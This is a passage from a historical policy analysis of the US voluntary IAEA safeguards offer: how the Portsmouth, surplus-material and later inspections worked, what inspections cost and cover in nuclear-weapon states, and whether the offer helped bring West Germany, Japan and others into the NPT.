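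Houck also concludes that inspections did not compromise industrial or commercial secrets. This is harder to establish than a cost, because a company may never learn that it has lost a secret, and Houck, a government official reporting on his own government's programme, was unlikely to disclose a leak. He also does not give the inspectors' nationalities, so his account cannot show whether American firms ever admitted the Soviet inspectors whom West Germans had feared.

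The uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, is a better test because inspectors had to enter rooms that contained serious secrets. The plant was to use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Operators connect many centrifuges in a "cascade", and each stage raises the enrichment a little. A plant built to make reactor fuel can produce uranium for weapons if the operator changes the connections or feeds the product through again. Inspectors might miss this if they check only what enters and leaves the plant. They have a better chance of noticing if they walk through the cascade halls, but they might also learn how the centrifuges are built and arranged, which has commercial value and could help another country make a bomb.

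The countries with an interest in centrifuges worked on this problem in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Australia, Japan, West Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States took part, along with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom. They agreed to let inspectors into the cascade halls to look around and take radiation measurements, to verify that the plant was making only low-enriched uranium. The conditions of access protected confidential details of the design.

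The United States put Portsmouth on the eligible list in July 1983, as the group had agreed, and the IAEA selected it the following month. The plant was still under construction and had no centrifuges yet. Inspections began when the first nuclear material arrived. According to the State Department history, inspectors had "limited frequency, unannounced access" to the cascade halls. An operator therefore could not hide rearranged pipes before a visit, but the limit on visits reduced how much inspectors could learn about the centrifuges.

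The US government and the IAEA began negotiating the detailed rules for the centrifuge plant in November 1984 but never got to use them in normal operation. The Department of Energy cancelled the centrifuge project in June 1985, workers removed the nuclear material in July, and the plant came off the list.

At Portsmouth, inspectors therefore tested access to the cascade halls but not the full system at a working plant. This probably contributed more politically than technically to the methods used abroad. European and Japanese operators were being asked to open their cascade halls, and the United States had agreed to open its own under the same approach. The anti-discrimination clause that produced the rotation did not apply to Portsmouth either, so the agency could have kept inspecting the plant for as long as it operated. Of all the American plants selected, Portsmouth came closest to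 being treated on equal terms with its foreign competitors.

Concern about losing secrets persisted after inspections began. In a summary for American plant managers, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* describes the possible loss of classified and proprietary information to inspectors as the main American security concern about the agreement. The agency had a reason to stress this risk, since managers who take it seriously prepare better for inspections. Still, American diplomats had played down much the same concern when West Germans raised it in the 1960s. The record supports the view that careful rules let inspectors do their work while protecting secrets, but it does not show that the original worry was foolish.

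### Surplus weapons material after 1993

The commercial rotation lapsed at the end of the 1980s. The IAEA selected no American plants between 1990 and 1993 because it was short of money, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Inspections resumed in 1994 for a different purpose.

In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would accept safeguards on nuclear material it no longer needed for defence. The existing agreement provided at least part of the legal basis. Inspectors began checking highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington. The government planned to add plutonium at Rocky Flats in Colorado. The agency also took on highly enriched uranium that the United States had brought from Kazakhstan in 1994 under Project Sapphire and sent to a plant at Lynchburg, Virginia.

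By the mid-2000s the agency was inspecting four sites every month: Oak Ridge, Hanford, Lynchburg and a store of highly enriched uranium at Savannah River in South Carolina. The more frequent visits make sense because this material is much easier to turn into a weapon than spent fuel at a power station. The United States reimbursed the agency, so other member states did not have to pay for inspecting American surplus material.

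These inspections did little for German or Japanese companies, since none of them competed with the American government in storing surplus weapons material. The State Department says Clinton's initiative was meant to show that the dismantling of weapons was open and irreversible. Inspections can support the claim of openness, because they let an outside body confirm that declared material is still in the store, but irreversibility depends on American policy, because the government can withdraw the material after giving notice. The inspections still gave other states evidence about material from the weapons programme, which inspections at Exxon's factory could not have provided.

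The government later moved much of this activity to fewer sites. It planned to transfer the uranium at Oak Ridge to Savannah River and expected inspections at Oak Ridge to end in 2005. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's answers to questions about IAEA safeguards, the K-Area Material Storage Vault at Savannah River was the only American site that still had inspectors by December 2020. Inspections at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Lynchburg had therefore ended.

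Some material may since have been withdrawn from safeguards. *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2024) quotes the IAEA's conclusion for 2022 that material at selected plants in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as the agreements allow. The IAEA added that there had been no withdrawals in France, Russia or Britain. It did not say so of the United States or China, which suggests that at least one of them had withdrawn material. A government might withdraw material for disposal rather than for weapons, and the IAEA's conclusion does not specify the purpose.

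### The list and the selected plants in 2026

The list of eligible facilities has remained long. In 1985 it had about 250 entries, including every commercial power reactor, all the factories making fuel for them, around 80 research and test reactors and some 30 other facilities. In 1998 it had 214 plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and 36 belonging to the Department of Energy, at 11 sites. By 2020 the total was close to 300. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, a 2026 filing on the paperwork the agreement creates, counts 256 eligible licensees, excluding the Department of Energy's sites.

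The total somewhat overstates what can usefully be inspected. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) lists operating and shut-down power reactors together under its first heading. An inspector at a closed reactor might still find spent fuel to count, but a foreign utility would learn nothing from the visit about inspections at a working power station.

The IAEA has selected four of the 256 licensees. Three are fuel factories: Framatome at Richland, Westinghouse at Columbia, South Carolina, and Global Nuclear Fuel at Wilmington, North Carolina. Exxon owned the Richland factory in 1981. The fourth is URENCO's centrifuge enrichment plant at Eunice, New Mexico. The NRC's web page *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* describes the four as selected to send accounting data. They report under the protocol and have no routine inspections.

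The IAEA no longer inspects commercial plants in the United States. By 2020 it had inspected about 20 American facilities of all kinds, of which only 12 were plants licensed by the NRC. Its annual report for 2022 lists only one American site under safeguards, a storage facility. For 2024 the agency again concluded that safeguarded material in the nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards as the agreements allow, according to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

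The NRC estimates that each selected plant spends 780 hours a year, or about 15 hours a week, on the required accounts and procedures. At the filing's rate of $317 an hour, this comes to roughly $247,000 a year. The true cost is probably lower, because $317 is what the NRC charges for its own professional staff, and a factory's bookkeepers are likely to cost less. The NRC emailed all four plants to ask about the burden, and none commented. This is weak evidence that the burden is small, since a company that found the work costly could easily have said so.

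The NRC also says in the filing that it expects no new requests from plants to keep sensitive design information on their own premises, but it budgets 12 hours a year for each selected plant to keep such records. Manufacturers evidently still value this protection, even without routine inspections.

URENCO's enrichment plants in Germany and the Netherlands undergo routine inspection under comprehensive safeguards agreements, but in New Mexico the company only supplies design information and nuclear material accounts. The Portsmouth plant admitted inspectors to its cascade halls without advance notice before it began normal operation, so the American enrichment industry is now under lighter safeguards than it accepted in 1983.

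The NRC expects the IAEA to select one more licensee within three years, but does not name it or say whether it will host inspectors. The NRC also encourages companies designing new plants to plan for safeguards from the start, because adding cameras and measuring points to a finished building costs more.

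## Why most eligible plants are not inspected

The IAEA must inspect nuclear plants in Germany and Japan, but in the United States it generally has only the right to do so, which makes American inspections an easy place to save money. The agency has needed to save for most of the agreement's life. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, described a "no growth" funding policy that had constrained the agency since 1985, even as its responsibilities grew. Limited staff and money also led the agency to inspect each American plant for only two years, according to *Safeguards implementation at US facilities during 1986 and 1987*.

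The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a new method for planning inspections that still has to fit within existing resources. The agency is applying the method to non-nuclear-weapon states first and will consider the nuclear-weapon states later.

### Inspection days in the nuclear-weapon states

In 1986 inspectors spent about 900 person-days in the four nuclear-weapon states that then had agreements (the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union) and about 7,400 in non-nuclear-weapon states, according to von Baeckmann. The four states received 11 per cent of the total. Early planners had suggested between a fifth and a third of the effort that full safeguards in these states would require, but the agency never reached a fifth. Much of the 900 person-days went on material that the agency had to safeguard under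 other agreements, which left fewer for inspections it was free to choose.

The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections it makes in these states, as Hiroshima for Peace notes. However, its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), a restricted document that later became public, gives a full count.

| State | Eligible facilities, 2018 | Selected for inspection | Person-days of inspection |
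|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 292 | 1 | 19 |
| Britain | 61 | 3 | 188 |
| China | 25 | 3 | 61 |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 6 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 123 |
| Total | 417 | 11 | 397 |

The total was less than half that of 1986, even though China had joined the other four. The United States had 70 per cent of the eligible facilities but received 5 per cent of the inspection effort. Including travel and rest, inspectors spent 33 days there, compared with 1,867 in Iran and about 13,600 worldwide.

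The amount of inspection a state receives evidently depends more on the type of plant than on the length of its list of eligible facilities. France offers only material that it designates itself, yet it had six times as many person-days of inspection as the United States. Enrichment plants accounted for 290 of the 397 person-days and stores of nuclear material for 93. Inspectors did no routine inspections at power reactors in any of the five states.

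The pattern seems to have changed little since. The five states had ten selected facilities in 2024, according to JAEA. In Britain, the agency made 37 inspections at four facilities in one reporting year, according to the *Safeguards annual report 2024* from the ONR, the British nuclear regulator.

### How long a full rotation would take

In early 1985 the agency had four American plants under full safeguards: a fuel factory, two power reactors and the unfinished Portsmouth centrifuge plant. The eligible list had about 250 entries, so this was about 1.6 per cent of it. If the agency had replaced all four plants every two years, it would have needed about 125 years to cover the list.

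About 135 of the 250 entries on the list were power reactors, judging by the numbers of other plants. The agency chose two reactors every two years, so a full rotation would have taken about 135 years. A reactor that ran for forty years would have had roughly a 30 per cent chance of being selected, and inspections would then have lasted only two years.

The five fuel factories, by contrast, could each expect a turn within ten years. The rotation was therefore a plausible way to share the burden among fuel manufacturers, but few electricity companies would ever be selected.

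### Whether the inspections verify anything

The cost of inspections matters more because inspections in nuclear-weapon states produce little of value. Even if inspectors account for all the uranium at an American fuel factory, they rule out almost nothing, since the United States may lawfully make weapons from other material or withdraw the factory's uranium from safeguards.

Hibbs (2013), a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, judges in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* that safeguarding one more plant in a nuclear-weapon state would usually have minimal or even zero value. The value would be greater if the IAEA covered all peaceful plants, because it could then detect material moving from civilian to military use. Since inspections cost money from the first plant but most of the benefit comes only when the last plants are covered, an agency that can afford to inspect only a few has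 little reason to start.

The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect how little it can establish. For 2018 it reported no indication that anyone had diverted safeguarded material in the five states. In June 2024 it instead reported no indication of "undeclared withdrawal" (IAEA, 2024). The newer wording is more exact, because a nuclear-weapon state that declares a withdrawal breaks no rule.

Defenders of these inspections reply that they have other uses, such as training inspectors and developing methods. At a British centrifuge plant, for example, the agency developed a "yes/no" test for highly enriched uranium in pipes carrying uranium hexafluoride. Von Baeckmann also credits the inspections with teaching the agency how to handle reports on very large stocks. These benefits are real, but the agency can get them by inspecting a handful of modern plants, so they justify inspecting an unusual enrichment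 plant but not a hundred similar reactors.

Inspections can also confirm transfers between states. If a Japanese company sends spent fuel to France for reprocessing, Japan records the fuel leaving the country, and inspectors at the French plant can check that it arrived and track the plutonium extracted from it. Hibbs writes that some commercial reprocessing contracts require safeguards on plutonium in France and Britain, and that the IAEA inspects a Russian-supplied enrichment plant in China because Russia's supply agreement required it. Confirming transfers is probably the best argument for inspections under the present rules, since a specific customer or supplier wants to know what happened to specific material. It also helps explain why the United States receives so few inspections, if fewer of its plants hold material on such terms.

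### Preparing for a ban on production for weapons

The case for inspections would change if nuclear-weapon states promised to stop making material for bombs. On 27 September 1993 President Clinton proposed a treaty, usually called a fissile material cutoff, that would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear explosives or outside international safeguards. States could keep the material they already had, but inspectors would need to check that they were not producing more for weapons. An inspection at an American enrichment plant could then reveal a treaty breach, as an inspection in Germany can now.

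Von Baeckmann had made a similar argument in 1988. He expected safeguards in nuclear-weapon states to matter more once arms reductions began, because inspectors could verify that civilian material no longer went into weapons and that material released from military use stayed out of them.

In *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff Convention* (1996), Dougherty, Fainberg and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory compiled a database of about 875 facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel. They estimated the inspection effort by multiplying the number of plants of each type by the inspection days such a plant normally needs, and costed each day at about $8,000. For comparison, the IAEA's entire inspection effort in 1993 was about 8,200 person-days, on a safeguards budget of $65 million.

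| What inspectors would cover | Person-days a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| All peaceful nuclear activities, as in non-nuclear-weapon states | 35,000 | $280 million |
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and plants that store or process their product | 29,000 | $230 million |
| Lighter checks, mainly on production and on where the product goes | 10,000 | $80 million |

The broadest option would have needed about 850 more inspectors, when the agency had about 200. The estimates leave out surprise visits to suspicious sites, which Dougherty and colleagues estimated would require another 2,880 person-days and $23 million a year, assuming three visits to each state.

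These figures are rough. Two years earlier, Fishbone and Sanborn (1994), also at Brookhaven, had estimated 29,000 person-days for the broadest option, using public information on about 650 facilities. Dougherty and colleagues report that the IAEA's estimate was 25,400 person-days and $140 million. Brookhaven had information on more military sites than the IAEA and assumed a higher cost per day.

Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, would account for about 60 per cent of the 35,000 person-days. One large plant needs 935 person-days a year because inspectors must follow the plutonium continuously while the plant runs. A light-water reactor needs only nine. The total would fall sharply if some of the reprocessing plants closed, as Dougherty and colleagues thought likely.

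They also suggested that the agency could save money in the United States by checking the American government's own safeguards system instead of inspecting every plant itself. They argued that the American stockpile was already so large that secret attempts to add to it were "not credible". This may be right about motives, but it would be an awkward position for Washington to take. A laboratory funded by the American government was proposing that other countries rely largely on American controls, and West Germany had complained about this kind of special treatment in the 1960s.

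No cutoff treaty has followed, so inspections can at most serve as practice for verifying one. Inspections in Britain, France and China provide some useful practice, since most of the inspection effort in the five nuclear-weapon states goes to enrichment plants. The single American site inspected in 2018 provided much less.

### The cost of inspecting only civilian plants

The Brookhaven total overstates the cost of Johnson's offer because it covers eight countries and includes military reprocessing plants, which the offer excluded. The American share was about 5,100 person-days, including 2,140 for reprocessing plants and about 1,010 for the 111 reactors then in operation. At $8,000 per person-day, inspecting all the reactors would have cost about $8 million a year, or 12 per cent of the safeguards budget. Brookhaven assumed nine person-days a year per reactor, but inspectors had spent 20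 to 25 at each of the first two American reactors. Even at that rate, inspecting all 111 would have cost around $20 million a year.

Newer estimates are scarce. Hibbs reported in 2013 that people in Vienna expected verification of a cutoff to cost about three times the safeguards budget, perhaps over $300 million a year. The cost for civilian plants alone can be roughly estimated from the agency's 2018 accounts. That year it spent €138.6 million from its regular budget on safeguards and had 721 facilities under them, or about €192,000 per facility. At that average, inspecting the other 291 eligible American facilities would cost about €56 million a year, a 40 per cent increase in spending. The true cost could well be lower, since the American list includes many small research reactors and closed power stations.

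An increase of this size would be hard to get approved because some member states resist any growth in the budget. But the agency does not always have to pay for inspections itself. Hibbs repeatedly asked about its policy while Mohamed ElBaradei was Director General, from 1997 to 2009, and was always told that the agency would add inspections in a nuclear-weapon state only for a specific benefit or if a member state was willing to pay. The United States has paid for inspections of surplus weapons material and of the process that dilutes highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel.

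In 2018 the United States and Russia paid the whole cost of safeguards in their two countries through contributions outside the IAEA's regular budget. The agency spent €6.8 million from that budget on inspections in Germany and €18.6 million on those in Japan. The United States also supplied €20.4 million of the €29.9 million in extra contributions that the agency allotted to safeguards that year. It could therefore have paid for inspections at many more of its civilian plants if it had considered them worth the money.

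Hibbs quotes a member of the IAEA's Board who argued in 2013 that outside funding challenges the agency's "impartiality and independence". If the inspected state pays, it can influence which inspections take place without refusing any. The United States funded inspections that supported its disarmament policy, while inspections of its commercial plants had to compete for money from the agency's regular budget.

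### Whether the chance of inspection equalises burdens

An eligible American plant that the agency never selects bears almost no burden, although one defence of the offer is that the possibility of selection burdens every eligible plant. The possibility of a tax audit can similarly influence everyone who files a return, even when the authority examines few of them, but it does so by deterring cheating. The industrial complaint against safeguards was about the cost and intrusion of the inspections themselves. Inspecting two reactors for 15 person-days a year each averages only about 0.2 person-days per reactor across all 135 or so.

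The right to inspect may still have influenced the US government's approach to safeguards abroad. Selected American plants would face the same procedures, so the government had some reason to avoid demanding methods that American companies would find intolerable. The rules for centrifuge plants may reflect this. But this influence depends on a real prospect of inspection, and it must have weakened as American companies went decades without being inspected.

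A programme much smaller than full coverage could still show that safeguards cause no commercial disadvantage. The three fuel factories and one enrichment plant that now only send in accounts are the American plants most like those of foreign competitors. On Brookhaven's figures, a fuel factory needs 80 person-days of inspection a year and a centrifuge plant 79, so inspecting all four would take 319. The IAEA spent about that many person-days on inspections in Britain and France together in 2018. At Brookhaven's rate, the inspections would cost about $2.6 million a year in 1993 prices.

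## Whether the offer brought states into the treaty

Inspections under the American agreement began in 1981, about five years after West Germany, Italy and Japan joined the NPT. If the offer persuaded them to join, they were relying on a promise that the United States had not yet carried out.

Several officials have claimed that the promise helped persuade other states to join the treaty. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the American and British offers "instrumental" in getting key industrial countries to accept the treaty, and cites public statements by West Germany and Japan. Houck took a similar view in 1985. Von Baeckmann calls the offers "an additional inducement" for certain countries in one passage, and in another says that safeguards in nuclear-weapon states "contributed significantly" to the acceptance of safeguards elsewhere. His example for the stronger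 claim, however, is a single paragraph of the declaration that West Germany made on signing. The claims are based on much the same documents, so they do little to corroborate one another.

### Reactions in 1967 and 1968

Canada provides the clearest sign that the offer changed a government's position. In September 1967 its representative told NATO's council that Canada would reconsider its objection to "discriminatory" safeguards if the United States and Britain publicly undertook to accept them on their own peaceful activities, according to the history of the negotiations released by the U.S. State Department (2018). The two countries did so in December, and Canada ratified the treaty in January 1969. But Canada was not among the states that were hardest to persuade. Its representative explained that the Soviet Union would not accept inspection, which suggests that Canada was already looking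 for a way to drop a demand it could not win.

West Germany already knew of the planned offer by the time of that meeting, where Grewe, its ambassador to NATO, said the offer lessened the discrimination in the American draft of the treaty. This makes it hard to measure the offer's effect by comparing German attitudes before and after Johnson's speech on 2 December. Even so, the public reaction to the speech was warm. President Saragat of Italy welcomed it immediately, and Brandt, the West German foreign minister, called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls".

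When Johnson spoke, the treaty negotiations were deadlocked over the safeguards article, because the Soviet Union and the Euratom countries disagreed about how far Euratom could rely on its own inspections instead of the IAEA's. The speech did not end the deadlock. American negotiators hoped it would win over West Germany and Italy at a NATO meeting on 6 December, in time to finish the treaty text that year. At the meeting, Grewe, the West German representative, was willing to consider only one of three proposed wordings, and he asked for four assurances. The offer partly met one of these, that safeguards be reciprocal and non-discriminatory. The other three were that safeguards apply only to materials, that talks between Euratom and the IAEA start without a Soviet veto, and that the United States take account of the progress of those talks before it ratified the treaty. Italy could not support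 any of the three wordings.

The deadlock ended in January 1968, when the Soviet Union accepted a text that let Euratom negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA. A West German spokesman called the draft "quite remarkable progress" and said the Euratom countries would continue to control themselves, with the IAEA only verifying the results.

In December the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had argued that the allies objected less to safeguards than to the treaty's first two articles, which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons, and to the prospect that these would apply indefinitely. The agency was resisting a State Department proposal to replace binding safeguards with a recommendation, so it had a reason to play down the trouble safeguards caused. But West Germany's requests over the next few months support its argument. West Germany asked for easier rules on amendment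 and withdrawal, an American declaration on the defence of Europe, protection against nuclear blackmail, and steps to stop East Germany from gaining status through the treaty. Unequal inspection no longer came up in these exchanges, either because the offer had settled it or because the issue had never been central.

Japan was more concerned with how inspections would work. American experts who visited in November 1967 told Japanese officials that Johnson was planning an offer. The Japanese welcomed the planned offer but were not entirely satisfied. They wanted an overall review of IAEA safeguards once the treaty came into effect.

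### What states declared when they signed and ratified

The table compares the progress of the offer with the decisions of states that had raised objections. The signature dates are from *Verdrag inzake de niet-verspreiding van kernwapens* (1970), an issue of the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's treaty gazette.

| Date | Progress of the American offer | Decisions of objecting states |
|---|---|---|
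| December 1967 | Johnson announces it | |
| January 1969 | | Canada ratifies the NPT; Italy signs |
| November 1969 | | West Germany signs |
| February 1970 | | Japan and Australia sign |
| March 1971 | An IAEA committee finishes its work on how to carry it out | |
| May 1975 | | West Germany and Italy ratify |
| June 1976 | | Japan ratifies |
| September 1976 | The IAEA's Board approves the agreement | |
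| 1977 | The United States signs the agreement | Safeguards agreements for Euratom's members and Japan take effect |
| December 1980 | The agreement takes effect | |

When West Germany signed the treaty, it issued a nineteen-paragraph statement, which IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reprints in English. In paragraph 18, West Germany stressed the "vital importance" it attached to the United States and Britain fulfilling their assurances, for the sake of equal economic and scientific opportunities. It also hoped that other nuclear-weapon states would give similar assurances.

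The wording is strong, but West Germany went further in paragraph 17, where it declared that it did not intend to ratify the treaty until Euratom and the IAEA had concluded an agreement that met its demands, including a fair division of costs. It repeated the condition about Euratom in an accompanying note. It could have made ratification depend on an American safeguards agreement too, but chose not to.

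The offer is more prominent in the declaration that West Germany made on ratifying in May 1975, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1976). In this declaration of only six points, West Germany dropped its demands about Euratom and costs, presumably because negotiators had largely met them, but stressed "once again" the vital importance of the American and British undertakings. It linked them to its understanding that safeguards would not put German industry at a disadvantage in international competition. The government evidently still cared about the promise more than seven years after Johnson made it. Yet it ratified before the United States had signed an agreement, and so gave up its best means of holding Washington to the promise.

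Japan followed a similar pattern on 3 February 1970. It stated that its safeguards agreement must not be less favourable than those that other states concluded "individually or together with other states", a phrase that clearly covers Euratom, and it promised to consider the matter fully before ratifying. It also said that it greatly appreciated the American and British declarations and hoped that both countries would carry them out faithfully. Japan therefore linked ratification to equality with its European competitors, but not to inspections in America.

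Italy did not mention the offer in the twelve-point declaration it made on signing, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes nucléaires* (1970). It did express the hope that Euratom and the IAEA would reach an agreement. Italy confirmed the declaration when it ratified. If the offer had been decisive for Italy, one would expect it to appear among the twelve points. The omission is not conclusive, however, because Italy also attached two parliamentary motions that the treaty series does not print.

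One of Italy's commercial worries was beyond American control. Roberto Gaja, a senior official in the Italian foreign ministry, told American diplomats in September 1967 that France might escape Euratom's safeguards and so attract nuclear investment. France was staying out of the NPT, and inspecting American plants would not reduce a French advantage.

### Other explanations for the signatures and ratifications

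West Germany signed the treaty after a change of government. On 13 October 1969 the British foreign secretary listed it among six European states that had not signed, and a member of parliament asked whether the change might alter its attitude (Hansard 1969). Brandt became chancellor later that month, and West Germany signed five weeks afterwards. His Social Democrats favoured the treaty, but in the previous coalition they had governed with the Christian Democrats, who were split on it, and the Christian Democrats' Bavarian allies, who opposed it. That coalition had not signed, although the offer had been available to it for nearly two years.

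West Germany also received assurances about its security. Before signing, it sent a message complaining about its talks with Moscow on articles 53 and 107 of the United Nations Charter, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*. These articles make exceptions for action against enemy states of the Second World War, and West Germany feared that the Soviet Union might cite them to justify intervention. At the signing ceremony, Secretary of State William Rogers said that, in the American view, the Charter gave no right to intervene unilaterally by force in West Germany. He also reaffirmed American guarantees to NATO, according to a summary of *State Department Telegram 199360 to US Embassy Bonn* (1969).

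Japan and Australia may have been responding to a deadline. The treaty came into force on 5 March 1970, and states that had not signed by then could join only by acceding, which would bind them at once. A government that signed in February could show support and still delay ratification for years, as Japan did.

The agreement between Euratom and the IAEA best explains when the European states ratified the treaty. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all did so on 2 May 1975, although they had not all raised the same objections. In September 1967 the Dutch had said they would sign if negotiators settled three points about the safeguards article and confirmed Euratom's role in writing. None of the points concerned inspections in America. If the American offer had governed the timing, the Netherlands would have had no obvious reason to ratify on the same day as West Germany.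 But all five countries belonged to Euratom and had signed its agreement with the IAEA in 1973. In a telegram, the US Embassy Bonn (1969) had identified the result of the negotiations between Euratom and the IAEA as the condition for West German ratification.

INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement of 1971, probably helped too. West Germany and Japan had both asked for inspections to concentrate on "strategic points", and Japan wanted procedures to be as simple as possible. The model agreement adopted the idea of strategic points and limited inspection days. It came too late to explain the signatures of 1969 and 1970, but it directly reduced the burden on German and Japanese plants, which inspections in America could not do. Its effect on ratification is hard to separate from that of the Euratom agreement, which was based on it.

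The cost to the West German government, at least, no longer looked alarming. In its bill to ratify the treaty (Bundestag *Drucksache 7/994*), the government expected safeguards to add to federal spending only through higher contributions to the IAEA and the European Communities. It could not yet give a figure, and its assessment did not cover costs to companies.

These events better explain when states acted than whether they would have joined without the offer. The offer stood unchanged from December 1967, so it cannot account for West Germany signing in 1969 rather than 1968, though every German government could still have counted on it. The declarations of 1969, 1970 and 1975 suggest that withdrawing the offer would have caused a serious quarrel, but not that West Germany or Japan would have stayed out of the treaty. Their diplomats also had reason to stress the promise whatever its true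 importance, because they wanted the United States to keep it. Von Baeckmann's "additional inducement" therefore seems fairer than the State Department's "instrumental".

The offer may have mattered more for the text of the treaty than for later decisions to join. The United States promised separately to accept safeguards that the Soviet Union would not let the treaty require, which gave US allies a reason to accept an unequal article. American officials made this argument to Romania in March 1968, according to the U.S. State Department history. They said the offer had reduced the discrimination, and that Moscow would refuse to conclude a treaty that imposed safeguards on everyone. Romania proposed its amendments anyway, though it ratified the treaty in February 1970.

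The offer may also have had an indirect effect. Switzerland signed the day before West Germany but declared that it would submit the treaty to parliament only when enough other states had joined. If the offer helped bring in West Germany, it would also have made it easier to bring in Switzerland.

### India and Brazil

American officials also used the offer to try to win over India. In February 1968 they instructed the US ambassador to tell the Indian government that the American and British offers should meet the concern about commercial discrimination. In April American officials mentioned Johnson's offer again to Jaipal, a foreign ministry official who was preparing a paper on the treaty for the cabinet. Jaipal was sympathetic to the treaty and expressed his appreciation.

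On 18 April a cabinet committee decided that India should not sign the treaty in its present form. The American embassy attributed the decision entirely to domestic politics. Vikram Sarabhai, head of India's atomic energy commission and a leading opponent of the treaty, objected to much more than inspections. He had told the American ambassador that the treaty would not restrict the weapons of the nuclear powers and would leave China free to develop its own.

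In April 1968, Brazil sent other United Nations members a list of five faults in the draft treaty. They included the lack of a real commitment by the superpowers to disarm, the treaty's failure to be universal, and an unfair balance of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The last complaint was the closest to the subject of Johnson's offer. Brazil made it four months after Johnson had promised to open American plants to inspectors, so it evidently wanted much larger concessions.

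Indonesia signed in March 1970 but said it would consider ratification only after its national security concerns had been met. In its statement in the United Nations Treaty Series, it asked for safeguards that would not hamper economic development but did not mention the American offer. The offer seems to have appealed mainly to governments that had a nuclear industry to protect and were already fairly close to joining the treaty.

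### The agreements of the other nuclear-weapon states

All five nuclear-weapon states eventually made voluntary offer agreements. According to von Baeckmann, the first four differ in both scope and the IAEA's obligations.

| State | In force | What is open to inspection | The IAEA's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | August 1978 | All civilian nuclear material, with exclusions for national security | A right and an obligation |
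| United States | December 1980 | All civilian nuclear material, with exclusions for national security | A right |
| France | September 1981 | Material that France designates | A right and an obligation |
| Soviet Union | June 1985 | Several power stations and research reactors on a Soviet list | A right |

China's agreement followed in 1989. Hibbs describes the French, Russian and Chinese agreements as more restrictive in scope than the American and British ones.

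Britain made its offer alongside the United States rather than simply copying it. Both governments made their offers to help the same negotiations, and the preambles of their agreements state the same aim. The British agreement took effect more than two years before the American one.

France and China are harder to explain as cases of reciprocity under the NPT, because both made their safeguards agreements before joining the treaty in 1992. France said its purpose was to encourage more states to accept safeguards. It also had a commercial reason to admit inspectors, because it had contracts with foreign reprocessing customers.

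The Soviet agreement looks more like a response to the American example. In December 1967 Chancellor Kiesinger wrote to Johnson that nobody could expect the Soviet Union to do the same. West Germany and Japan nevertheless asked the other nuclear-weapon states to match the American and British promises, and West Germany repeated the request in 1975. The Soviet agreement came into force in June 1985, shortly before a conference to review the NPT, so the Soviet government may also have wanted something to show there.

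Von Baeckmann mentions another possible motive. Some IAEA members argued that a nuclear-weapon state whose citizens serve as inspectors abroad should accept inspectors at home. This argument would have been awkward for the Soviet Union, since West Germany and Italy had objected to Soviet inspectors in the 1960s. In the agreement itself, the Soviet Union said it aimed to promote the NPT, develop safeguards and encourage more states to accept them.

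The timing of these agreements gives little support to von Baeckmann's view that implementing the offers, as well as making them, encouraged states to accept safeguards. The first four took effect between 1978 and 1985, yet he wrote in 1988 that efforts to extend safeguards to all peaceful activities in non-nuclear-weapon states had stagnated over the previous ten years. This stagnation does not prove that the agreements had no influence, because most willing states had already joined and holdouts such as India had other reasons for staying out.

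### Demands for wider inspections since 1985

The complaint about unequal inspection continued after the industrial states had joined. The parties to the NPT hold a review conference every five years. At the 1985 conference they expressed satisfaction that four of the five nuclear-weapon states had made safeguards agreements. They also recommended further study of whether extending safeguards to more of those states' civilian plants would be economic and practical.

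The 2010 review conference went a little further, asking for more inspections rather than recommending a study, but it kept the qualifications about cost. In Action 30 of its final document, it called for wider safeguards in nuclear-weapon states "in the most economic and practical way possible", taking into account the IAEA's resources. It added that comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply to every state once nuclear weapons had been eliminated. Hibbs points out that the parties adopted the document by consensus. Any nuclear-weapon state could therefore have blocked stronger wording, which explains why the document also stressed that the agreements were voluntary.

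These requests have had little visible effect. Inspectors spent less than half as much time in the nuclear-weapon states in 2018 as in 1986. At a June 2013 meeting of the IAEA's Board, one member urged all five states to widen their agreements, particularly to cover enrichment and reprocessing plants, but the Board could not agree that week on the agency's budget for the coming year.

Hibbs doubts that wider inspections would persuade critical states to support other treaties, such as a ban on nuclear tests or on producing material for weapons. He thinks developing countries and most non-nuclear-weapon states care far more about disarmament than about unequal safeguards. This is one analyst's judgement from 2013, not a survey finding, but it is consistent with the reasons India and Brazil gave in 1968. Hibbs does think that a greater commitment from the nuclear-weapon states might ease the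 grievance over unequal safeguards to a limited extent.

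## The additional protocol of 1998, a second American offer

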